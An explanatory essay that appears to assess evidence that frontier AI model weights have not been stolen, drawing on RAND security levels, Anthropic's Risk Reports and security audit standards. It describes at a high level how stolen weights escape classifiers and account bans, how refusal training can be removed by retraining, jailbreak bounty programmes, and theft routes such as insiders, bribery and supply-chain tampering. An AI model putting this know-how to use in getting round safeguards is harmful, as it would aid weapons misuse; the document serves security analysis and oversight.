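# Evidence that a frontier AI developer's model weights have not been stolen

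## What the claim says and why a misuse argument needs it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, often keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions to these servers and get answers back, while the weights stay on the servers.

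This arrangement allows a developer to argue that a model is safe to release even if it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. In this misuse argument, the developer claims that people who want to do harm will gain little from the deployed model because of its safeguards. The argument also depends on the claim that no relevant attacker has a copy of the weights. This claim, the no-theft premise, is easy to leave unstated. The evidence for it includes security audits, staged attacks, network monitoring and the history of espionage, and it is much stronger for some attackers than for others.

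### Safeguards and where they sit

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that a developer uses to stop people drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. Four kinds matter most here: developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that read questions and answers and block the harmful ones), monitor usage for signs of misuse, and ban the accounts of people they catch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said that it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find that misuse partly because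 Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

A thief who runs the model on other machines has no account for the developer to close and leaves no usage records with the developer. The developer's classifiers don't screen this use, because they are separate programs that the thief has no reason to install. Training builds refusals into the weights, so the stolen copy keeps them, but further training can remove them. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead researcher of the best-known study of weight theft said that guardrails of this kind "don't really matter" to someone who can retrain the model.

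Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run these models on their own hardware, and some remove the safety training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with such a model "those safeguards are gone". He was talking about lawful downloads, but a thief with a copy of a closed model is in the same technical position. The closed model's developer, however, may have judged it safe to release only because it had safeguards.

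*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the study Nevo led at the American research organisation RAND, found that a thief needs only two further things to abuse a stolen model. The first is computing power to run it, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). By comparison, reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken these, and a price per token leaves out the difficulty of obtaining machines large enough for the job. Even so, using a model costs far less than making one. The second is the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights, since it is far smaller and more employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

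### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Someone who steals model weights makes a copy, and the original keeps working as before. The developer therefore cannot show that its weights have not been stolen by checking that it still has them.

A developer cannot recover stolen weights, because even if the police find one copy, nobody can be sure that it was the only one. According to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, a leading model's weights had leaked once for certain by 2024, and twice on a looser count. People knew about the Meta leak because the model appeared online, but a spy or a criminal group would have good reason to keep a copy private.

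One copy can also serve many people, because the holder can duplicate the file or run it as a service for others. The danger may persist after better models appear. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in a contest between countries over who has the best AI, a stolen model loses some of its value as the field advances. But if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, he said, it is no comfort that the developer has a more capable one a few months later.

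### Where the premise enters the argument

A misuse argument can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI and several collaborators have published an example about a hypothetical developer. The developer first has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to get round them. It then models real-world risk using that estimate, tests of what the AI can do, and assumptions about who might misuse it. After release, it keeps looking for new ways round the safeguards, for instance by paying people who report them. If the estimated risk rises too high, it strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

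The testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards on the developer's own assistant. Someone who steals the weights does not have to make that effort. Repairs made after release do not help either, because the developer cannot update a copy it does not control. The measurements in such a case may be sound for customers of the product but still cover only part of the risk from the model.

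Theft is partly a separate issue from deployment, since a thief can take a model that the developer never released, but a misuse argument still needs to address it. Release affects exposure because, as RAND noted, commercial models have to be highly available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. More importantly, most people who read a misuse argument want to know whether the model will help someone do harm, and they will not much care whether that person was a paying customer.

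The premise matters less if attackers can freely download a model that is just as dangerous, because stealing the developer's model would then add little to what they can do. It matters most when the developer's model is closed and well ahead of any publicly available model, which is also when attackers have the most reason to steal it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Statements about weight security tend to conflate three claims: that the weights are too hard to steal, that a theft would have been noticed, and that no theft has happened.

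The claim that theft is too hard is about prevention, and its meaning is unclear unless it specifies the attacker. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency. The evidence comes from examining the defences: who can access the weights, what an auditor found, and how far a hired team of attackers got. The number of attempts also matters. RAND asked experts to score how likely a single operation using a given technique was to succeed, and warned that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely.

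To show that the developer would have noticed a theft, one has to test which exit routes its monitoring covers, whether a staged theft triggers an alert, and whether anyone acts on that alert. A company can be good at preventing theft but poor at detecting it, or the reverse. However, good detection is not enough for a misuse argument, which relies on the premise that the weights have not been stolen. If the alert comes after a copy has left, the developer gains valuable knowledge that the premise is false but cannot make it true again.

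The no-theft premise is a statement about the past, and direct evidence for it is very hard to get. Theft can be proved, for example by a copy appearing online, but to prove that no theft occurred, a developer would need a complete and trustworthy record of everywhere the weights have been and everything that has left those places. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A record of one setting would not show a copy taken from another. Skilled intruders may also tamper with the records, and RAND's benchmarks call for hardware protection of monitoring logs only at the second-highest level of security.

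Developers usually base the premise that no theft has occurred on the other two claims. They infer that theft probably did not happen because it was hard, and because it would have raised an alarm and none was raised. Both inferences are reasonable, but they tend to fail against the same attackers. An intelligence service skilled enough to get in is also the intruder most likely to stay hidden. RAND observed that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

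The premise also has to stay true. A theft next month would undermine an argument that was sound on the day of release.

Politicians have begun to ask for this evidence. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters that the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for information about their defences. The report distinguishes weight theft from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but few cases of stolen weights are known. The small number could mean that thefts are rare, or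 that victims rarely find out.

### Attacker classes and security levels

Most people in the field describe which attackers a defence can stop in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the class with the same number.

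| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access |
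| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. At SL5, one "could plausibly" claim that the system stops most top-priority operations, which is weaker wording than for SL4. Reaching a level therefore makes theft by the class of attackers it is meant to stop less likely but does not rule it out.

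RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3. RAND left them out of SL2 even though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a developer at SL2 has shown little about the risk from its own staff. In an example Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, 50 employees can read the full weights, and each is 98% certain not to leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 98% is assumed rather than measured, but the example shows why RAND's advice for SL3 so strongly emphasizes reducing the number of people with access.

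RAND also said in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an ongoing effort to develop a standard for that level.

The levels rest on expert judgement, drawn from about thirty interviews and a review of known attacks. Nobody has measured how often systems at each level are broken into. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Confidence in a claim such as "we are at SL4" should reflect both this disagreement and any doubt about whether the developer has put the measures in place.

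RAND has since extended the scale. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the five attacker classes and the five levels unchanged, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting the techniques and know-how used to build models. They call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 when they need to distinguish the two sets. They agree with the earlier study that an adversary that obtains the weights gains a capability it can use at once, without doing its own research.

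The 2024 study also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve bribery, extortion, tampering with a supplier's products, planting a job candidate, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. Eight of the 38 looked infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a developer that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

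An attacker needs only one combination of methods that works. As RAND stressed, extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. Similarly, a clean result from a test of the company's network is evidence about that network, but it does not show whether attackers would have succeeded through a supplier or a member of staff.

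### A safeguard that stops 99% of misuse

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99 out of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help from its product. If people make 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed. Now suppose one group has a stolen copy of the model, has trained the refusals out of it, and makes another 10,000 attempts. The safeguards stop none of them. If the developer improves its safeguards until they stop 999 out of every 1,000 attempts, successes through the product fall from 100 to 10, but the group with the stolen copy gets as much help as before.

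## How published misuse arguments treat theft

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a good example of how a developer handles theft in practice. It is the first such report under the current version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, and it covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use.

Two of its chapters concern chemical and biological weapons. The first is about known weapons, which individuals or small groups with limited resources might try to make with a model's help. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". The second is about novel weapons, possibly worse than anything seen so far, which would take a better-resourced team to make. Anthropic rated that risk low, with substantial uncertainty.

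### Which models need the premise

Anthropic protects its models at two levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is a stronger set of protections for models that could give real help with a weapon if people had full access to them. The company argues that ASL-2 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to people who want to do harm. A thief would have full access, so this argument holds whether or not anyone has stolen the weights, but it only works for weaker models.

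Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February, has ASL-3 protections, and the case for its safety depends on the premise that its weights have not been stolen. The best indication of what a thief would gain comes from a trial of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, although every participant made critical errors. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%.

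The test group had roughly what a thief would have, a capable model without safeguards. A real thief would also have more than two days and could train the model further. Anthropic removed some training data to make Opus 4.6 less dangerous, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly reverse this with further training. The company did not repeat the two-day trial with Opus 4.6, so nobody outside it knows how much larger the gain from stealing that model would be.

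### Two routes by theft

Anthropic lists eight ways someone might get sustained help with a known weapon from an ASL-3 model. It considers a publicly known jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the most likely. Two of the others involve theft. In variant 5, an attacker steals the weights to have a private model without safeguards. In variant 6, a thief makes a copy without safeguards relatively widely available, and someone else uses it to work on a weapon.

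Anthropic's only stated reason for thinking variant 5 unlikely is that stealing the weights would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". It names nothing that would limit the harm once someone has a private copy. Its argument about jailbreaks, by contrast, relies on several limits. Most of the jailbreaks it has found make the model's answers worse, and the company can fix a weakness after learning of it, but neither of these limits applies to a stolen copy.

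"The majority of attackers" is also a weak standard, because most attackers are amateurs. The risk depends on whether the capable minority would use the model to build a weapon or pass it to someone who would. Anthropic's reason is still fairly good for the people this chapter is mainly about, because someone who needs a chatbot's help to make a known pathogen probably can't also break into a frontier developer.

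For variant 6, Anthropic's second reason is that the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and taking action to shut it down. The company would plausibly notice, since Anthropic can also find a copy that many strangers can find. Whether it could shut the copy down depends on how the thief shares it. If the thief runs the model as an online service, a hosting company or the police can close it. Anthropic expects a weapons project to need guidance over weeks or months, so a service that lasts a few days would be of limited use. But if the thief releases the file itself, everyone who has downloaded it keeps it. The file's size helps a little, because Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte, and a person of modest means would struggle to find machines that could run them.

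The difficulty of theft is a weaker reason in variant 6 than in variant 5, because the thief and the weapon-maker are different people. The thief could be an employee with access to the weights, or a state-backed group that later loses control of its copy. Anthropic excludes both from its claim that theft is difficult. A spy would usually keep the copy private, but an employee who thinks powerful models should be public would not.

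A thief could also sell the weights privately to a few buyers, a case that falls between the two variants. Anthropic treats the private sale of a jailbreak as a separate route (variant 3) and argues that it is unlikely, partly because every buyer would have to keep the secret and partly because the purchase could expose the buyer. In the public text, Anthropic does not make a similar argument for stolen weights, and the weapon-maker is either the thief or one of many people with access to a widely available copy. A private sale would give the company much less to notice. Anthropic redacted variant 7 completely, so it may have considered this case there.

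### Theft in a risk estimate

Anthropic's ratings are verbal. A numerical estimate, such as the one in AISI's example safety case, would need a separate term for theft.

A simple version shows what the term depends on. Call the harm that would follow if everyone had the model without safeguards 1. Let *r* be the fraction of that harm that remains when the safeguards are in place, *q* the probability that someone steals the weights, and *s* the share of the total danger that comes from the people the stolen copy reaches. When these numbers are small, the total risk is about

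*r* + *q* × *s*

Suppose the safeguards leave 1% of the harm. If a thief keeps the copy private, as in variant 5, *s* might be one in a thousand. Even a 10% chance of theft would then add only 0.01 percentage points. If the copy spreads widely, as in variant 6, *s* might be a half, and a 2% chance of theft would add a full percentage point and double the total. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer needs to say who might end up with a copy as well as how hard the weights are to steal. Counting attackers can also mislead, because a single attacker, such as a state weapons programme, may account for a large share of the danger.

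### Attackers outside the scope

The appendices to Anthropic's February report set out which attackers the ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build attacks on software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about;
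- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

A footnote defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access rather than their skill, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer of ordinary ability who can ask for an afternoon's access is therefore outside the scope of ASL-3. The insiders still in scope would first have to get past the access rules, much as an outsider would. RAND designed SL3 to handle insiders with significant access, so ASL-3 as Anthropic describes it covers less than SL3 on this point. The definition also leaves it unclear whether "insiders" include staff at cloud companies, although Anthropic offers Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

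Whether these exclusions matter depends on who steals the model and who then uses it:

| Who steals the weights | Who uses the model | Within the ASL-3 scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group with modest resources | The same group, for a known weapon | Yes |
| A criminal gang | A buyer who wants a known weapon | Yes, unless the gang has state-level means |
| An employee who can request access | Anyone who obtains the leaked copy | No |
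| A state programme that targets Anthropic | Its own scientists, for a novel weapon | No |

The exclusions fit the chapter on known weapons fairly well, apart from leaks by employees, but they do not fit the chapter on novel weapons. In that chapter, Anthropic is concerned with moderately well-resourced programmes, and it cites a US State Department report on treaty compliance as credible evidence that secret ones exist. A state with such a programme may be able to use the kind of attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

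In February this mismatch did not defeat the argument, because Anthropic relied on the model's limits. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced programmes, in which case they would gain little by stealing it. The evidence was mixed. In one trial, experts using the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus made 5.6 critical errors on average, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the concern. But on a test of creative biology the model scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs.

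Anthropic also recommends that, once a model can help with novel weapons, developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For known weapons, Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft, and it believes it meets this standard. Under these recommendations, a model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons will probably need protection from attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

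### The controls and the redactions

To support its claim that theft is difficult, Anthropic lists ten security controls. Six of them mainly hinder an outsider who has stolen a password or planted malicious software:

- Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot easily defeat.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can connect to systems that hold weights.
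- Employees' devices run only approved software.
- Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject operations that come from unapproved network locations.
- Barriers between parts of the network make it harder for an intruder to move from one to another.

Another safeguard caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments, and another prevents anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. The remaining two are a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and a central system that monitors the logs for unusual activity.

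These are sensible measures, and together they would make theft hard for a criminal gang. But the list describes what Anthropic has installed and gives no results. It omits the share of machines each control covers, how often the monitoring raises an alarm, and whether anyone has staged a theft to test the measures. Some of the wording is also modest: Anthropic writes that its programme "attempts" to provide layered defences and that it has tried to align broadly with established certification frameworks.

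Of the ten controls, the two-person rule is most clearly aimed at an employee acting alone, and Anthropic redacted part of its description. Anthropic also redacted the section directly after the one on weight security in the weapons chapter, and the whole appendix just before the one that lists the controls. The reason it gives is public safety, which is reasonable because details of a defence can help an attacker, but the redactions leave outsiders to take more on trust.

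Some people do see the full text of such documents. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its internal stress-testing team and technical staff can read the redacted passages. It also promised access to some external reviewers and planned to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. The assessment covers harm that a model might cause on its own and leaves out deliberate misuse by people, so it does little to support the no-theft premise. However, Anthropic does admit in it that, while developing the model, it found errors in its processes, including its security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

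### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the company had more capable models to protect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 is the general release and has broader classifiers, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Since the classifiers are separate from the weights, anyone who steals Fable 5's weights also has those of Mythos 5.

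Anthropic also has an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and criticises Anthropic for still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still designs those precautions to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new kinds of attack. It now adds that no frontier developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. This is Anthropic's judgement, and its competitors may know things about their own security that it doesn't. But if Anthropic is right, no frontier developer can rely on its defences alone to support the no-theft premise against the strongest states.

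The August report lists the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them without identifying which six, as ai.rud.is points out, whereas the February list had a visible redaction on only one. Readers know that most of the controls have some limitation, but they can't tell how serious the limitations are.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, and ai.rud.is summarises its reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so highly motivated attackers may become too sophisticated for those defences. Finally, stricter checks on customers, limits on accounts that leave no stored data, and defences against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model by other means, which makes theft more attractive.

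This last point complicates the estimate above, which treated the safeguards and the chance of theft as independent. Better safeguards lower *r*, but they may also raise *q*, because some determined attackers may turn to theft. A developer that strengthens its classifiers should therefore check whether its weight security still matches the value of the weights.

thezvi notes that in the August report, Anthropic also retrospectively raised its February rating of known-weapons risk from "very low" to "low", after discovering that some contractors' traffic had run without biological classifiers for eleven months. Nobody had stolen anything, but Anthropic had been too confident about a safeguard that it ran itself and could inspect at any time. It is harder to check whether an intruder has copied the weights, so the same kind of mistake is easier to make about theft.

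For novel weapons, the rating remained low with substantial uncertainty. According to thezvi, Anthropic bases this on a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the top of each range (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) gives 0.2% per decade for each actor. thezvi asks whether the chance of success depends on how much the AI helps, and theft would affect the estimate through that same chance. If a stolen model doubled one programme's chance of success, that programme's contribution would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%.

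The argument that states would gain little from stealing the model has also become easier to dispute. On thezvi's reading, the evidence showed that Mythos 5 helped considerably with biological work, and Anthropic discounted this by pointing to the model's weak strategic judgement. Anthropic has also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic may be right that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but the case for leaving states out of scope depends on that assessment, which is harder to defend than it was for Opus 4.6.

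### Difficult to steal, or looked for and not found

A developer could support the premise that its weights have not been stolen with at least three statements. It could say that theft would be difficult, that it has no evidence of theft, or that it looked for signs of theft in specified ways and found none. The last is the most informative because readers can judge how likely the search was to detect a theft, whereas having no evidence means little if readers don't know whether anyone looked.

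In the February chapter on known weapons and the appendix on weight security, Anthropic claims that theft would be difficult. In the public text of those parts, it doesn't state that it has no evidence of theft or that it has searched for stolen copies. The premise therefore depends on the quality of the defences, though the omission is not a sign that a theft has occurred.

The same chapter is much more specific about jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that since May 2025 it has not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across the whole range of dangerous questions, for its upgraded classifiers. More than 100 hackers a month take part in a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and outside firms search hidden parts of the web. Anthropic notes that when those firms find nothing in private forums, it is hard to tell whether there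 was nothing to find or they failed to get in.

A similar passage about theft would name the places the company had searched and estimate how likely a stolen copy would be to appear there. Anthropic says its outside firms look for public jailbreaks, black markets for jailbreaks, and leaked keys that give access to its models. The public list does not include stolen weights, though Anthropic redacted part of that passage.

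The August report does contain a denial about one incident. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says nobody accessed the weights, as ai.rud.is reports. The denial is easy to believe, because such a key lets its holder send questions to a model but does not normally give access to the model's files. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether an intruder could have reached the weights by another route.

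## Third-party audits and certifications

Anthropic has published a list of the security controls it has installed, but readers have to take the company's word that they work. Companies in other industries address this kind of doubt by hiring outside auditors, who read confidential records, check whether the company does what it claims, and give a conclusion that customers and regulators can use without seeing the records. An audit can support the claim that the weights are hard to steal, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen them, because most auditors examine the defences and do not look for signs of theft.

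### How auditors test a control

Suppose a developer claims that no employee can open the weights without a second employee's approval. An auditor would check this rule in roughly six steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree the scope, meaning which systems, which period and which standard the audit covers. If they include the servers that answer customers but leave out the research computers, nobody will check the copies on the research computers.
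2. The auditor reads the written policy and asks whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. A policy that lets managers approve their own requests would fail here.
3. The auditor asks for a list of all requests for access during the period, picks some at random, and looks for proof that a second person approved each one before the access began.
4. The auditor interviews the people who make and approve requests, because daily practice may differ from the policy. An approver might admit to clicking "yes" without reading.
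5. The auditor tests the control directly, for example by watching an employee try to open the weights without approval and confirming that the system refuses.
6. The auditor writes an opinion on whether the control had a sound design and worked in practice, and lists any exceptions.

If an auditor checks a list of requests for access to the weights and finds no exceptions, this shows that employees who asked for access generally got a second person's approval. It shows less about anyone who copied the weights without asking, since that person would not be on the list. A careful auditor would compare the list with the servers' records of who opened the files. This would expose some thefts, but only if the servers record every access and the thief has not altered the records.

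### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Technology companies most often cite two kinds of security audit, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Neither is specific to AI.

An accounting firm produces a SOC 2 report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and states that its controls meet the institute's criteria, and the accountants give an opinion on that statement. In a Type 1 report, they assess the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is stronger because they also test whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three and twelve months.

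ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation has to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, assign responsibility and review the results. A certification body first reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks every year.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
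| What the auditors attest | The company described its system fairly, and its controls had a suitable design and worked over the period | The organisation manages information security in the way the standard requires |
| Who chooses the scope | The company picks the system, the period and any criteria beyond the compulsory ones on security | The organisation sets the boundaries and picks controls after assessing its own risks |
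| What outsiders usually see | The full report, but only after signing a confidentiality agreement | A short certificate that states the scope |

A company chooses which systems its SOC 2 audit covers, and those systems may not include every place where the model weights are stored. Most customers who ask for a SOC 2 report want to know whether their own data is safe, so the company has good reason to build the audit around the systems that hold customer data. Many SOC 2 reports also leave out the cloud provider's controls, on the understanding that the provider has its own report.

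Neither standard requires auditors to look for intruders, and a company that suffers a break-in can keep both credentials if it handles the incident properly. A SOC 2 report must describe significant incidents the company knows about, so a clean report is some evidence against a known theft, but not against one that nobody noticed. The standards also do not specify what kind of attacker the defences must stop, so the credentials do not show which kinds they would stop.

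*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty researchers for stricter outside checks on AI companies, describes conventional security audits as mature and common in the industry. It calls assessment of AI-specific problems, including the protection of model weights, "far less developed". A developer may therefore hold every standard certificate even though no outsider has closely examined the security of its weights, the asset that matters most to an argument about misuse.

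### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is probably the most detailed public account of a developer's audits. Anthropic said it held four credentials: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems), and Level 2 of CSA STAR (a cloud security scheme). All four required outside audits.

Anthropic did not state the scope of any of the credentials it held in May 2025. These credentials also probably provide little evidence of how well its newest controls worked, because a Type 2 audit covers a period that has already ended, and the company had just added more than 100 controls to reach ASL-3.

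Anthropic reported a more relevant set of audits, which covered defences meant specifically for weights. It said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it, so they seem to have done more than approve a finished plan. But Anthropic did not name the auditors, list their suggestions or say which ones it adopted, although it described a process for investigating and fixing audit findings. A review of a design also can't show whether the controls later worked.

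In the same document, Anthropic listed unfinished work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It said it would work to reduce the exceptions and bring in outside experts more often for audits and other tests. An exception is a machine, account or task that a rule doesn't apply to. Most large companies have some, usually for good reasons. But a thief needs only one that leads to the weights, so an outsider would learn more from the number and location of the exceptions, which Anthropic did not publish, than from the list of controls.

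No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit of its weight security. Such audits may exist in private, and the reviews of Anthropic's design were at least a step towards one. Published work by outsiders has mostly concerned the models' behaviour. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, but it examined harm that a model might cause on its own rather than the security of its weights.

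They also say outsiders have verified so little partly because developers' claims are often too vague to check. For example, an auditor could test whether every computer holding the weights refuses access without a second person's approval, but could do little to check a claim that theft would be very challenging for most attackers.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express this difference. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's honesty.

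| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through the interface that customers use but with more settings; some internal documents; a few interviews | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, unredacted safety cases, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical |
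| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware inspections, short-notice visits and logs that reveal tampering | Very little: the company may be trying hard to cheat |

The paper loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing.

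At AAL-1, auditors learn little about the company beyond the one system they examine and take most of what the company tells them on trust, so the audit provides almost no evidence that the weights have not been stolen. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit would provide much evidence about weight security, because auditors should be able to find basic failures of security controls, and gaps between policy and practice, in the areas they examine. At AAL-3, auditors would directly verify every important part of the company's security arrangements.

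The authors judged in January 2026 that current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. No independent body has checked this. Several of them work at METR or Apollo Research, which carry out assessments of this kind, so they know the practice from the inside but are also rating their own organisations' work. Their judgement is more believable because it is unflattering. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called the last two dates uncertain.

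AAL-4 audits would resemble arms control inspections more than financial audits. Several independently chosen teams would have access to the whole organisation and could inspect its buildings at short notice. Logs throughout the infrastructure would reveal any tampering, and inspectors would take some hardware apart to check for modifications. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting theft or hidden computing power. Under the proposal, governments would probably have to take part to give the audits legitimacy and supply national security information.

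The AAL scale is only partly suited to assessing theft. It mainly measures how well auditors could catch a company that lies to them, but a company that has lost its weights to a skilled spy may honestly believe that it hasn't. Some of the tools for catching liars would also help to catch thieves, since an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to get past the same logs. However, the blind spots that remain at AAL-3 include tampered hardware from suppliers and unknown flaws in widely used software, which a state might exploit. A high level would therefore do most to increase confidence that criminals and ordinary insiders have not stolen the weights.

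### Searching for a past intrusion

In a compromise assessment, investigators look for signs that an intruder is or has been inside an organisation's systems. They collect data from laptops, servers and cloud accounts, such as running programs, login records and connections to outside addresses. They compare this data with known traces of attackers, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that a hacking group has used. They also look for unusual behaviour, such as an account that logs in from two countries within an hour. The investigators follow each lead until they find an innocent explanation or an intrusion.

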